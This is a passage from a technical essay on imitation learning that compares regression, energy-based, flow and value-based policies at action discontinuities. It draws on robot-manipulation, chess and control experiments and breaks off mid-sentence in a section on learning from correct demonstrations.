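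The particle task does not completely isolate the effect of jumps. The scripted expert remembers whether it has reached the first goal, while the policy has to infer this from the particle's recent positions and velocities. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from hidden context.

On a real robot arm, which learned from camera images and human demonstrations, the differences were larger:

| Task | Energy-based policy | Regression policy |
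|---|---|---|
| Push a red block, then a green one, into assigned slots | 85.0% | 35.0% |
| The same, in any order and into either slot | 88.3% | 55.0% |
| Insert a block with 1 mm of clearance | 83.3% | 6.7% |
| Sort eight blocks by colour | 48.3% | 19.6% |

Each figure averages 60 trials. A partial insertion counted as half a success, and each correctly sorted block as an eighth. Florence and colleagues attribute the gap on the insertion task to its discontinuity, since the robot has to nudge the block just far enough and then stop. The second task, where the order and the slots were free, had one of the smallest gaps. One would expect it to have the largest if the main advantage were being able to represent several actions for the same context.

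But these trials did not isolate the effect of the jump. The demonstrators were people, who may not always have acted the same way in the same context. For the insertion task, the energy network also had layers twice as wide as the regression network's.

Another of their experiments shows that an energy-based model can help even when there is no jump. The task was to report the coordinates of a green dot in an image, a continuous function with one right answer for each image. With few training images, the energy-based model's squared error was between a tenth and a hundredth of the regression model's. Better generalisation from images could therefore explain part of the gap on the real robot.

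Regression also did better in some comparisons. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, it scored 12,802 and the energy-based policy scored 9,436. The expert in that task was a continuous network, so there was no jump to represent. The researchers had also tuned the energy-based policy for other tasks, which may explain part of the gap.

### Why energies were hard to train

*Conditional Energy-Based Models for Implicit Policies* (Ta, Cousineau and colleagues, 2022) describes a series of failed attempts to improve on this method. The original explanation treats the training loss as an estimate of the log-loss over all possible actions, but the paper points out that this holds only if the wrong actions are sampled uniformly from the whole range. Langevin sampling draws them mostly from regions where the current energy is low, and the loss does not correct for that.

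They also found a mistake in the sampling step. With a step size of $\lambda$, the noise should scale with $\sqrt{\lambda}$, but the original method scaled it with $\lambda$. Correcting this made the policies worse. Reducing the noise even further sometimes helped, because it placed the wrong actions very close to the demonstrated ones.

Ta and colleagues offer a partial explanation. The loss was originally designed to make one variable as informative as possible about another, and training against wrong actions close to the right one forces the network to assign low energy only to a narrow region around the right action for each context. The trained energy can therefore be far steeper than the distance function in the proof. They also trained an energy on contexts and actions jointly, so that unfamiliar contexts counted as wrong too. This version fitted the training data within a few passes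 but generalised very poorly to new contexts. In results they call preliminary, their own method for choosing wrong actions did about as well as the original on the particle task.

### Sampling one action instead of averaging

Other models avoid outputting the average action by sampling from a distribution over actions. A *mixture policy* outputs several bell curves, each with its own centre, width and weight. It picks one at random according to the weights, then draws an action from it.

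In the worked example, suppose the two centres stay at −1 and +1, with negligible widths, and the weight of +1 rises smoothly as $1/(1+e^{-20x})$. The average action is then $\tanh(10x)$, which is as steep at zero as imitator A, the ramp with $w = 0.1$. But each sampled action is either −1 or +1, and the mixture often picks the wrong one only near $x = 0$, where the choice hardly matters. Its average regret is therefore 0.004, against 0.068 for the ramp, even though its mean squared error is about four times as large (0.139 against 0.033).

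Mixture policies can be fragile in practice. Florence and colleagues tested one in a simulated task where an arm pushed a block to a target. The policy succeeded in every run when it received the positions of the objects, but in only 10% of runs when it received camera images instead. A regression policy succeeded in 87% of runs with camera images.

A *discretised policy* divides the action range into bins and learns a probability for each. It can put high probability on the bins at the two ends and almost none on the bins between them. Some versions add a second output that adjusts the action within the chosen bin or group to recover the precision lost in rounding.

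A *diffusion policy* starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an action remains. A *flow policy* moves the noise along a learned velocity field instead. During training, the computer takes a demonstrated action $a$ and a noise value $z$ from a standard bell curve, and mixes them in the proportion $t$, a number between 0 and 1:

$$I_t = t\,a + (1-t)\,z$$

The network takes $I_t$, $t$ and the context as input and is trained with squared error to predict the velocity $a - z$. To act, the policy draws a new noise value and follows the predicted velocity from $t=0$ to $t=1$.

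Although the loss is squared error, the final action need not be an average. Suppose the expert picks −1 and +1 equally often in some context. The best prediction at position $y$ and time $t$ is then

$$b_t(y) = \frac{\tanh\!\big(ty/(1-t)^2\big) - y}{1-t}$$

At $t = 0$ both actions are equally likely, so the velocity points towards their average, 0. As $t$ grows, a positive $y$ makes +1 increasingly likely, so the velocity turns towards +1. Every positive starting value ends at +1 and every negative one at −1. A starting value of exactly 0 stays at 0, which is the bad action between them.

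If the expert picks +1 with probability 0.7, the dividing point moves from 0 to −0.52, so 70% of random starts end at +1. A flow that always starts from zero noise therefore behaves like a classifier, and its output jumps from −1 to +1 where the probability of +1 passes one half.

### Does this explain why generative policies succeed?

Pan and colleagues write that early papers on diffusion policies credited the policies' success to capturing several expert actions for the same context. The networks in those comparisons usually differed too, so Pan and colleagues trained regression policies with the same networks as the flow policies by setting the noise and time inputs to zero. They used three architectures and 28 benchmarks, including one on which they fine-tuned π0, a large pretrained robot model. The flow policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mainly those that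 require high precision.

The next table gives results for some of the simulated tasks in which the policy received positions rather than images. It shows the best checkpoint for the best of the three architectures. The last column gives results for a two-step regression policy designed to find out which parts of a flow policy matter.

| Task | Regression | Flow | Two-step regression |
|---|---|---|---|
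| Fit a square nut onto a rod, mixed operators | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 95% | 98% | 97% |
| Complete four kitchen jobs | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Pass a hammer between two arms, skilled operators | 68% | 88% | 80% |
| Pass a hammer between two arms, mixed operators | 28% | 52% | 62% |
| Hang up a tool | 68% | 86% | 92% |

Reporting only the best checkpoint makes regression look better than it is on some tasks. For the T-shaped block, regression averaged 89% over the last five checkpoints and flow averaged 95%. Which method does better also depends on the input. With camera images and demonstrations from skilled operators, the best regression policy passed the hammer in 94% of runs and the best flow policy in 84%.

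Pan and colleagues then looked for signs that the flow policies had learned several distinct actions for the same context. They chose contexts where this seemed most likely, such as one where the robot could go round either side of the T-shaped block with equal success. They drew many actions from the policy in each context, and the actions always formed a single cluster. At the T-shaped block, all of them took the robot round the same side.

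They also tested the policies with zero noise instead of random noise, and then with the average of 64 sampled actions. If a policy had learned two separate good actions with a bad one between them, averaging the samples should ruin its performance.

| Task | Random noise | Zero noise | Average of 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shaped block | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Kitchen | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Hang up a tool | 80% | 78% | 76% |

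The small losses are strong evidence that, in most contexts these policies reached, the sampled actions had no harmful gap between them. A few contexts could still have such a gap, because a success rate averages over whole runs.

This seems to conflict with the behaviour of the kitchen policies, which completed the jobs in many different orders. But regression policies, which give only one action per context, showed about the same variety over 1,000 runs. Pan and colleagues attribute this to sparse data. When the context has many dimensions, two demonstrations are rarely close enough to conflict, so a policy can fit both by changing its action quickly between them. A choice that looks multimodal to a person watching the demonstrations is then a steep change in action as the context changes, and both kinds of policy learned it.

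### An expert that never varies

In the most direct test, Pan and colleagues removed multimodality from the data. They trained a flow policy to hang up the tool, ran it with zero noise so that it always gave the same action in the same context, and recorded its successful runs. They then trained new policies on these recordings.

| Demonstrations | Flow | Regression | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
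| Human | 78% | 58% | 20 points |
| Deterministic policy | 72% | 64% | 8 points |

The remaining 8 points cannot come from multimodality in the expert, so Pan and colleagues are right that multimodality alone does not explain flow's advantage. But they describe the difference as shrinking only somewhat, when it fell by more than half. The other 12 points could be due to people acting inconsistently.

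They could also be due to jumps. The new expert is a neural network and may switch between actions more gradually than the people did. The experiment changed the consistency of the demonstrations and possibly their smoothness, so it can't separate their effects.

The result also varies with the architecture. In a repeat with networks half the size, the best regression and flow checkpoints both reached 76% on the deterministic data with one architecture. With the other two, flow was ahead by 20 and 30 percentage points.

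Changing the loss gives some further evidence of averaging. When Pan and colleagues trained regression with absolute instead of squared error, the best success rate at hanging up the tool rose from 50% to 76% with one architecture and from 31% to 44% with another, but fell from 73% to 71% with the third. Since absolute error favours the median, we would expect an improvement if squared error had been averaging conflicting actions. Flow still had a higher success rate with all three architectures.

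### Can a flow change its action more sharply?

Flow policies could have another advantage even without multimodality. They run the network several times for each action, which resembles using a deeper network, and deeper networks can represent steeper functions. Pan and colleagues proved a limit on this. Suppose that, in every context, the expert's actions have a single peak at least as concentrated as a bell curve with variance $1/\kappa$ (formally, the distribution is *κ-log-concave*). If the ideal velocity field changes by at most $L$ per unit of context, then for any fixed starting noise, the action changes by at most

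$$L\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{\kappa}}$$

per unit of context, even with infinitely many steps. With a variance of 1, the same as the starting noise, the factor is 1.41. With a variance of 0.01, it is 1.005. Running the network repeatedly therefore adds almost no steepness.

The theorem assumes a single peak, which matters at a switching boundary. In the worked example, the expert always takes the same action in a given context, so each context has one peak, but the ideal velocity field jumps at zero and $L$ is infinite. A real network blurs nearby contexts together, so near the boundary it learns a distribution with peaks at both −1 and +1. This is the case in which a flow with fixed noise can jump while its velocity field stays smooth, and the theorem does not cover it.

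Pan and colleagues measured steepness in trained policies at 100 contexts where the demonstrated actions were most ambiguous. They disturbed the action slightly, let the simulator move to the next context, and recorded how much the policy's next action changed. The largest change over 64 disturbances, divided by the size of the disturbance, gives an approximate Lipschitz constant.

| Task and input | Regression | Flow |
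|---|---|---|
| T-shaped block, positions | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| T-shaped block, images | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Kitchen, positions | 14.07 | 12.43 |
| Hang up a tool, positions | 1.71 | 1.41 |
| Hang up a tool, images | 1.65 | 1.37 |

Flow was not steeper on any of these tasks. The regression policies may not have been steeper either, since the variation around most of these averages was larger than the difference between the policies. The measurement divides by the change in the previous action, not the change in context, so it also depends on how strongly the simulated objects respond and can't be compared between tasks. Measuring at a single disturbance size also can't distinguish a steep slope from a jump.

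They also trained small networks on 1,024 samples of $\sin(1/x)$, which oscillates faster and faster as $x$ approaches zero. Near zero, regression averaged the oscillations. Flow models produced scattered values there with random noise, and the same average as regression with zero noise.

This shows that a flow does not overcome a network's difficulty with fast changes, but the oscillations are a harder test than a single jump. Where they blur together, high and low values are about equally common, so a flow started from zero noise ends in the middle, as in the tie between −1 and +1. On either side of a single jump, one action is more common, and an ideal flow started from zero noise would end at that action.

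### Two rounds of regression

The two-step policy in the earlier table tests whether a policy needs to learn a distribution at all. Pan and colleagues call it the *minimal iterative policy*. The network first predicts an action from the context, then receives 0.9 times its own prediction as an extra input and predicts again. Training minimises the sum of two squared errors:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f_1(x) - a\big)^2 + \big(f_2(x,\; 0.9a + 0.1z) - a\big)^2\Big]$$

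Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the same network given different step labels, and $z$ is random noise. The policy uses no randomness when it runs. It matched nine-step flow on most tasks with two runs of the network instead of nine.

Both the noise and the second step were necessary. On the tool-hanging task, the full two-step policy succeeded in 80% of runs, averaged over architectures and checkpoints. The success rate was 54% for a single prediction with noise, and also 54% for two steps without noise. It was 42% for two steps with noise but no training target for the first prediction.

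On the hammer task with mixed operators, the two-step policy gives a single output, yet its best checkpoint succeeded in 62% of runs, compared with 52% for flow. This result is especially informative because Mandlekar and colleagues had found that success on this task fell by more than half when they replaced a mixture with a single output, which looked like evidence for multimodality.

But a policy with a single output may still avoid the average. Suppose −1 and +1 are equally common in the blurred contexts near a boundary. If the second step receives the value $y$, its best prediction is $\tanh(90y)$. A first prediction of 0.05 would reach the second step as 0.045 and produce a final action of 0.999. In principle, the second step can turn a gradual change in the first prediction into a near-jump in the final action.

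A trained network may sharpen the ramp much less, because the second step rarely receives inputs near zero during training. In this example, nearly all its training inputs lie within 0.3 of −0.9 or +0.9, and the network has to interpolate between the two groups. The success of the two-step policy therefore shows that these tasks don't require sampling from a distribution, but it doesn't show that selecting one of two separate actions is unnecessary.

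### The same error, different success

Flow policies did not owe their advantage to copying the expert more accurately. Pan and colleagues compared squared error on held-out demonstrations of hanging up the tool with success in actual runs:

| Architecture | Policy | Squared error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | Regression | 0.063 | 54% |
| U-Net | Flow, nine steps | 0.053 | 58% |
| Transformer | Regression | 0.084 | 18% |
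| Transformer | Flow, one step | 0.093 | 6% |
| Transformer | Flow, nine steps | 0.089 | 68% |
| Diffusion transformer | Regression | 0.063 | 20% |
| Diffusion transformer | Flow, nine steps | 0.080 | 76% |

With the diffusion transformer, regression had the lower error, but its success rate was only about a quarter as high. With the plain transformer, going from one step to nine raised the success rate from 6% to 68% but hardly changed the error.

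Pan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the policies act slightly away from the demonstrations. They moved the robot off the expert's path, found the most similar recorded contexts, and measured how far the policy's action was from the nearest weighted combination of the actions recorded there. Flow and the two-step policy stayed closer, a property they call *manifold adherence*. They think this helps because precise tasks tolerate errors in some directions much better than in others. They say they know of no mechanism that would make flow better at it than regression.

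Manifold adherence would miss averaging at a jump. The action halfway between left and right is a weighted combination of the two, so it counts as perfectly close to the recorded actions. A policy could score well on this measure and still drive straight into the post.

### Do these benchmarks contain costly jumps?

At least one of the tasks, which involves pushing a T-shaped block, seems to contain a jump. In an illustration from this task, flow policies with few steps produced paths that ran straight into the block, as we would expect from averaging between its two sides, while those with more steps went round one side. Yet the best regression policy scored 95% on the task. Touching the block in the wrong place probably does little harm because the robot can push it again, whereas a vehicle that hits a post gets no second try.

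The kitchen policies also switched abruptly between jobs, yet regression completed all four in 98% of runs, so most of these switches evidently did not lead to harmful intermediate actions. Pan and colleagues estimated returns for the actions that the flow policies sampled in ambiguous contexts, and found the best returns spread evenly among them. But those actions formed one cluster, so the estimates don't show how much return an action between two distinct alternatives would have lost.

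Their evidence is therefore strong against the claim that generative policies generally perform better because they represent several actions, but weaker against the narrower claim that a smooth policy fails at a sharp jump where errors have serious consequences, because these benchmarks were not designed to contain one. Tang and Hauser's quadcopter task was designed to contain such a jump, and a model that could represent it did much better than a single regression network. Testing from random starting points can also miss the problem, as it did for Zou and colleagues.

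Precise insertion remains the hardest case to interpret. Florence and colleagues found their largest gap there and attributed it to a discontinuity, while Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern and attributed it to behaviour away from the demonstrations. Florence and colleagues compared an energy-based policy with a regression network of a different size. Pan and colleagues matched the networks but compared regression with a flow policy. Training the two-step policy on the block insertion task would help show whether regression failed there because it gave a single action or because it computed that action in one step.

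## Can the learner be given a smoother target than the action?

Energy-based and generative policies can represent a jump, but they still have to learn where it is from the expert's actions. An engineer who can also obtain rewards can instead train a network to predict the reward, which does not jump. In the worked example, the reward $a^2 + xa$ changes by at most 1 per unit of context and at most 3 per unit of action, so a network can learn it without steep slopes. The policy then outputs the action with the highest predicted reward.

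Suppose that in some context the predicted reward $\hat r$ is within $e$ of the true reward at every action. Let $a^*$ be the best action and $\hat a$ the one the policy picks. The regret is

$$r(a^*) - r(\hat a) = \big[r(a^*) - \hat r(a^*)\big] + \big[\hat r(a^*) - \hat r(\hat a)\big] + \big[\hat r(\hat a) - r(\hat a)\big]$$

The first and last brackets are at most $e$ each. The middle one is never positive, because $\hat a$ has the highest prediction. The regret is therefore at most $2e$. The argument does not involve neighbouring contexts, so the bound is the same at a switching boundary as anywhere else.

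Imitator B reaches this bound. Its late switch corresponds to an error of 0.1 at both ends of the action range, and its regret is 0.2 just before it switches. Farahmand's bound on the average is tighter because B errs in few contexts.

Suppose an engineer measures the reward at 101 evenly spaced contexts and 101 evenly spaced actions, and predicts each reward from the nearest measurement. That measurement is at most 0.01 away in context and 0.01 in action, so $e$ is at most 0.04 and the regret is at most 0.08 in every context. A ramp fitted to the expert's actions at the same 101 contexts has a regret of about 1 at its centre. But the engineer needs 10,201 reward measurements instead of 101 actions, and most of them are for actions the expert would never take. Recording only the expert's own rewards would not be enough, because near the boundary they are all about 1, and a network fitted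 to them might well predict 1 for the action in the middle too.

In a longer task, $Q$ takes the place of $r$. If the estimate of $Q$ is within $e$ of its true value for every action in the contexts the policy reaches, the regret at each step is at most $2e$. By the performance difference lemma, a run of $H$ steps then loses at most $2eH$.

### Moves or values in chess

Chess is convenient for testing this because a chess program can evaluate any move, good or bad. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from games played on Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to evaluate each legal move for 50 milliseconds. They then trained the same kind of network on three targets. The clone learned to predict Stockfish's best move. The action-value network learned to predict the chance of winning after a given move, and its policy picked the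 move with the highest prediction. The state-value network learned to predict the chance of winning from a given position, and its policy picked the move that left the opponent with the lowest predicted chance.

The next table gives results for networks with 9 million parameters. The Elo columns come from two separate tournaments, each with the clone's rating set to zero. A lead of 200 Elo points corresponds to an expected score of about 76%.

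| Target | Moves that match Stockfish's | Puzzles solved | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | 63.0% | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| State value | 58.5% | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move (cloning) | 56.7% | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

Trained on the same games, the state-value policy matched Stockfish's moves less than two percentage points more often than the clone did, but it was 257 rating points stronger. Similarly, imitators B and C had equal accuracy but very different regrets.

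The action-value network had more training data. A position has about 29 legal moves, so a million games supplied 1.6 billion action values but only 55 million best moves. When Ruoss and colleagues gave each network 40 million labels, the action-value policy lost its lead over the state-value policy, but the clone was still about 250 points behind both. If anything, this comparison favoured the clone, because Stockfish has to evaluate every legal move to find the best one, so the clone's labels took about 29 times as much computation as the same number of action values.

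Ruoss and colleagues think the clone did worse because its labels contain less information. The best move alone does not show whether the second-best move is almost as good or loses the game. They suspect that training on Stockfish's preferences over all the moves would largely close the gap, but they did not try it. The value policies also use more computation, since they run the network once for every legal move in a position, while the clone runs it once.

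There is no move halfway between two chess moves, so the clone could not have failed by averaging. The experiment is good evidence that values are a richer target than actions, but it doesn't test whether they stop a policy from choosing a bad action that lies between two good ones.

Later results are less favourable to values. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, trained the same three kinds of policy on far fewer games and rated them in one tournament:

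| Training games | Cloning | State value | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1075 | 1028 | 1294 |
| 100,000 | 1467 | 1078 | 1521 |

With 100,000 games, the state-value policy was 389 points weaker than the clone, and the action-value policy was only 54 points stronger, despite having 29 times as many labels. The $2e$ bound suggests that this is because small datasets leave large errors in the predicted values. If those errors are larger than the differences between good and bad moves, picking the highest prediction is not much better than guessing.

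In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained one network to predict both values and moves. The target for moves was a search program's full distribution over them, not just its first choice. The network's rating was 2374 when it played its most probable move and 2466 when it played the move with the best predicted value, which took 20 times as much computation. A gap of 92 points instead of 250 would be expected if Ruoss and colleagues are right about the missing information. But AlphaZero's move predictions were also trained on a search program's full distribution, and in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament they were 215 points weaker than its value predictions. The design of the network mattered at least as much as the target here. When Chessformer played its most probable move, it was stronger than Ruoss and colleagues' largest action-value network and used less than a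 fiftieth of the computation.

Engineers can also smooth the value labels. A common approach divides the chance of winning into bins and trains the network to predict the right one, so a neighbouring bin counts as just as wrong as a distant one. *Stop Regressing* (2024) tested a method that spreads each label over the neighbouring bins. On the same chess data, this raised the largest network's puzzle performance to the level of AlphaZero with search. In a smaller test by Ruoss and colleagues, spreading the labels raised puzzle accuracy only from 80.6% to 82.0% and left the share of matching moves almost unchanged.

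Puzzle accuracy is an unreliable measure of playing strength, though. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained a Chessformer network further on puzzles alone. It then solved more puzzles than any other version in their study but lost roughly 260 Elo points.

### Recovering a reward from the expert's choices

For many tasks nobody can supply rewards. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour would be optimal, and then plans with it. Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, applied this to tasks whose reward depends on a fixed context, such as a patient's age and weight. In their main analysis, the reward in state $s$ and context $c$ is

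$$R_c(s) = c^{\top} W \phi(s)$$

where $\phi(s)$ is a list of known features of the state, such as blood pressure, and $W$ is the table of numbers to learn. Let $\mu_c^\pi$ be the discounted total of each feature that a policy $\pi$ is expected to collect. The policy's return is then $c^\top W \mu_c^\pi$, and the loss is

$$\text{Loss}(W) = \mathbb{E}_c\Big[\max_\pi\; c^{\top} W \big(\mu_c^{\pi} - \mu_c^{\text{expert}}\big)\Big]$$

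This is the regret the expert would have if the guessed reward were the true one. The algorithm guesses $W$, finds the best policy for that guess in each demonstrated context, and compares the features this policy collects with the expert's. It then adjusts $W$ to give more weight to whatever the expert collects more of. The loss is convex in $W$ and has a finite Lipschitz constant, even if the best policy jumps as $W$ changes. (A table of zeros also has zero loss, since every policy is optimal when nothing earns a reward, so the set of allowed tables has to exclude it.)

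In a new context, the learner calculates the reward and plans from there. For Ingebrand and colleagues' grid, where the reward is $c$ times the horizontal position, it would only need to learn that the multiplier on this product is positive. Planning would then produce the jump at $c = 0$, even if every demonstration came from contexts far from zero. Belogolovsky and colleagues report that their method worked well in contexts it had not seen, including a simulation of sepsis treatment built from patient records, while cloning struggled to find a good solution. Their method had more information, though, because it used the features and a model of how the state changes, and cloning used neither.

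The result also depends on which rewards the learner considers. Suppose the learner in the worked example is given the form of the reward, $a^2 + (x-b)a$, but not the number $b$. If the nearest demonstrations to the boundary are at −0.01 and 0.01, then $b$ must lie between them, and any value the learner picks in that range gives a regret of at most 0.02 in any context. A learner that considers rewards of the form $-(a - g(x))^2$, for smooth functions $g$, can also fit both demonstrations. But its best action is $g(x)$, which passes through every value between −1 and +1, so it produces the ramp again.

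### Scoring an action by its regret

A policy that outputs an action directly is faster than one that has to search for the action with the best prediction. An engineer can keep the direct policy and change only the loss, so that it measures regret instead of distance from the expert's action. This can change which policy is best. In the worked example, suppose all contexts lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and the network can't be steeper than the ramp with $w = 0.1$.

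| Policy | Mean squared error | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp from −1 to +1 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Always +1 | 2 | 0.05 |

Training to minimise squared error favours the ramp, but training to minimise regret favours the policy that ignores the context and always takes one side, because that is much safer than steering in between.

In 2014, Ross and Bagnell proposed a method called AggreVaTe, short for "aggregate values to imitate". It resembles DAgger, but collects returns where DAgger collects the expert's actions. One round works as follows:

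1. The imitator runs until a randomly chosen step.
2. It tries some action there, and the expert takes over for the rest of the run.
3. The computer records the context, the action and the total reward that followed.
4. The engineer adds this record to all earlier ones and trains the policy to choose actions that lead to high totals.

If $Q^E(c,a)$ is the expected total from taking action $a$ and then letting the expert finish, and $V^E(c)$ is the expected total when the expert acts from the start, the training reduces

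$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,V^E(c) - Q^E(c, \pi(c))\,\big]$$

averaged over the contexts the imitator reaches. The performance difference lemma holds with these values too, so multiplying this average by the number of steps gives exactly the return lost relative to the expert.

If a post is ten centimetres to the right, DAgger would record only that the expert goes left. AggreVaTe could learn that going right loses 0.2 and going straight loses 10.1, but measuring the second loss requires driving into the post. Each run also yields only one record, so the method is more practical in a simulator than on a real road.

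When the expert is itself a planning program, there is no need to try actions for real. *Model predictive control* (MPC) plans a short sequence of actions at every step, executes the first one and plans again. Ghezzi, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Nonlinear MPC via the Exact Q-Loss*, used the planner to score the imitator's action. They fix the first action at the imitator's output $u$ and let the planner find the cheapest way to continue:

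$$Q(x,u) = \min \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} L(x_k,u_k) + E(x_N) \qquad \text{with } x_0 = x,\; u_0 = u$$

Here $L$ is the cost of each step, $E$ is a cost on the final state, and the plan must obey the system's dynamics and limits. Exceeding a limit adds a penalty rather than being forbidden, so $Q$ is defined for every $u$. The loss is the average of $Q(x,\pi(x))$. It differs from the average regret only by the expert's cost, which the imitator cannot change. The planner also supplies the slope of $Q$ with respect to $u$, because this slope equals the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint $u_0 = u$, which the solver computes anyway.

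Following that slope can lead to the wrong action if $Q$ is not convex. In the worked example, the reward's slope in the action is $2a + x$. Suppose $x = 0.5$ and an untrained network outputs −0.5. The slope there is −0.5, so gradient training that raises the reward in this context moves the output to −1, where the regret is 1. Training on squared error would have moved it to the correct action, +1. The same slope helps near the boundary, where it pushes the output away from the middle. Ghezzi and colleagues give an example with a pole balanced on a cart. The best force is −25, but the tangent to $Q$ at a force of 15 is a misleading guide to the cost at −25. They warn that this might slow training.

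To avoid this, and to save time, they also tried a *Gauss-Newton* approximation. It requires each cost to be a squared length, $\|F(z)\|^2$, where $z$ stands for the states and actions in the plan. The method finds the expert's best plan $\tilde z$ and replaces the cost with

$$\|F(\tilde z) + F'(\tilde z)(z - \tilde z)\|^2$$

and it replaces the dynamics and limits with straight-line approximations around the same plan. The resulting loss is convex in $u$ and lowest at the expert's action.

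A convex approximation removes the misleading slopes, but it also removes the second good action. If the expert passes a post on the left, a convex loss with its minimum at that action can't penalise going straight into the post more than going right. The approximation therefore has the same flaw as squared error at a jump between two separate peaks.

Ghezzi and colleagues compared the losses on a cart-and-pole task, in which the controller had to keep the pole upright and the cart near the centre of its track, within limits on position, speed, angle and force. All the imitators collected data as in DAgger. The researchers trained each one ten times and tested it from 2,000 starting states at each level of difficulty. The costs below exclude the 1% of runs with the highest costs, or the highest 10% for the hard starts.

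| Loss | Cost: easy, medium, hard | Runs that broke a limit: easy, medium, hard | Batches per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.87, 2.27, 3.23 | 5.4%, 22.5%, 29.9% | 152 |
| Exact $Q$ | 0.92, 2.31, 3.27 | 0.5%, 9.0%, 14.7% | 4 |
| Gauss-Newton $Q$ | 0.88, 2.18, 3.08 | 0.2%, 8.8%, 15.4% | 15 |
| The MPC expert | 0.80, 1.89, 2.60 | – | – |

Compared with squared error, the two $Q$ losses reduced the share of runs that broke a limit, by about half on hard starts and by more on the others, at nearly the same cost. Ghezzi and colleagues describe the Gauss-Newton policy's cost on hard starts as significantly lower, but the difference from squared error was smaller than the spread between training runs. The expert's force changed abruptly over time. Squared error pushed its policy to copy those changes, while the other two policies were smoother and strayed further from the expert,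 so their errors were evidently in less harmful places. This advantage comes from a loss that accounts for the limits, and it doesn't require a choice between two separate good actions. The convex approximation did about as well as the exact loss, which also suggests that such choices played little part in this task.

### Demonstrations that break ties the same way

An expert's actions can also jump when the reward doesn't require it. If the reward is $a^2$ in every context, −1 and +1 always tie, and an expert who switches between them as the context changes gives the imitator a hard function to learn. If the expert always picks +1 instead, the reward is the same and the imitator only has to learn a constant.

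Kotary, Fioretto and Van Hentenryck (*Learning Hard Optimization Problems*, 2021) studied this question for networks that learn to imitate optimisation software. Such software may return very different solutions to nearly identical problems because the problems have symmetric solutions, or because the software stops at an approximate answer or uses random numbers. Kotary and colleagues linked these differences to the difficulty of learning and proposed a way to generate solutions that are easier to learn.

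Robot planners have a similar problem. In *Should We Learn Contact-Rich Manipulation Policies from Sampling-Based Planners?* (2024), Zhu, Zhao and colleagues found that a popular family of planners that explore by random sampling produced demonstrations with unhelpfully high entropy, meaning that the actions were hard to predict from the context. They changed their data generation to favour consistent demonstrations. In chess, Ruoss and colleagues chose arbitrarily whenever Stockfish rated several moves equally, so some of the clone's apparent errors may be moves that Stockfish rated just as highly.

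In the worked example, breaking ties consistently achieves almost nothing, because the only tie is at $x = 0$ and the expert still has to use −1 on one side of it and +1 on the other. The engineer can also let the expert give up a little reward for consistency. If the expert picks +1 whenever this loses at most 0.2, the jump moves from 0 to −0.1. When contexts lie between −0.1 and 0.1, this puts the jump at the edge of the range, so the demonstrations become constant, at an average loss of 0.05. The expert would have to accept losses of up to 2 to remove the jump if contexts ranged from −1 to 1.

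For a vehicle and a post, the equivalent is a rule such as "always pass on the left unless the right is much better". This rule removes the jump if every start allows a safe pass on the left. If the starts surround the post, every safe policy must jump somewhere, as Zou and colleagues proved. The engineer can still put the jump where vehicles rarely start.

### When many answers are correct

Breaking ties consistently is impractical for an expert who writes text. A mathematics problem, for example, may have millions of correct solutions that differ in method, wording or punctuation. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what a learner can achieve without predicting which correct solution the demonstrator would write.

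Theory about cloning usually assumes that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a small, known set. Joshi and colleagues assume instead that the reward, which determines the correct answers, belongs to a small, known set $\mathcal{R}$. The demonstrator may choose among the correct answers in any way. When the demonstrator is always correct, this assumption is weaker than the usual one. Each policy in a small set defines a reward that counts every answer the policy might give as correct, so the set of rewards is no larger than the set of policies.

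They show that training with log-loss can fail under this assumption. Suppose there are two possible rewards. Under one, only answer 0 is correct, and under the other, both 0 and 1 are. The first is the true reward, so every demonstration is 0. A policy that answers 0 to the questions in the training data and 1 to all others matches every demonstration, so it has the lowest possible log-loss. It would also be correct under the second reward, which the data doesn't rule out. But under the true reward, it is wrong on every new question. A real network trained only on zeros would most likely answer 0 to new questions too, but minimizing log-loss doesn't by itself require that.

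One could restrict the learner to policies that choose uniformly among all the answers that are correct under a given reward, but this can also fail. Suppose a question has 20 possible answers, of which 11 are correct under the true reward and 10 under a second reward. Only one answer is correct under both, and the demonstrator always gives it. The uniform policy gives that answer with probability 1/11 under the true reward and 1/10 under the second. Minimising log-loss therefore selects the second reward, however many demonstrations there are, and the resulting policy is correct only 10% of the time.

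Joshi and colleagues' learner handles both cases by letting the rewards vote. Every reward in $\mathcal{R}$ starts with a weight of 1. For each question, the learner gives the answer with the most weight behind it, and then sees a correct answer from the demonstrator, but not whether its own answer was correct. It updates the weights as follows:

- A reward that rejects the demonstrated answer gets a weight of zero.
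- A reward that accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's own gets double its weight.
- A reward that accepts both keeps its weight.

In each of the two examples, the demonstrated answer has both rewards behind it, so the learner gives it from the start.

The learner makes at most $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ mistakes. Whenever it makes a mistake, its answer had at least as much weight behind it as the demonstrated one, so the weight that doubles is never more than the weight that disappears. The total therefore never rises above its starting value, $|\mathcal{R}|$. The true reward's weight never drops to zero and doubles with every mistake, so after $M$ mistakes it is $2^M$, which cannot exceed $|\mathcal{R}|$. With 1,024 possible rewards, the learner makes at most ten mistakes, however many answers there are.

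For a fixed training set of $m$ demonstrations, the policy picks one of the learner's intermediate stages at random and answers as the learner would have at that stage. If the demonstrations are always correct, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its error rate is at most

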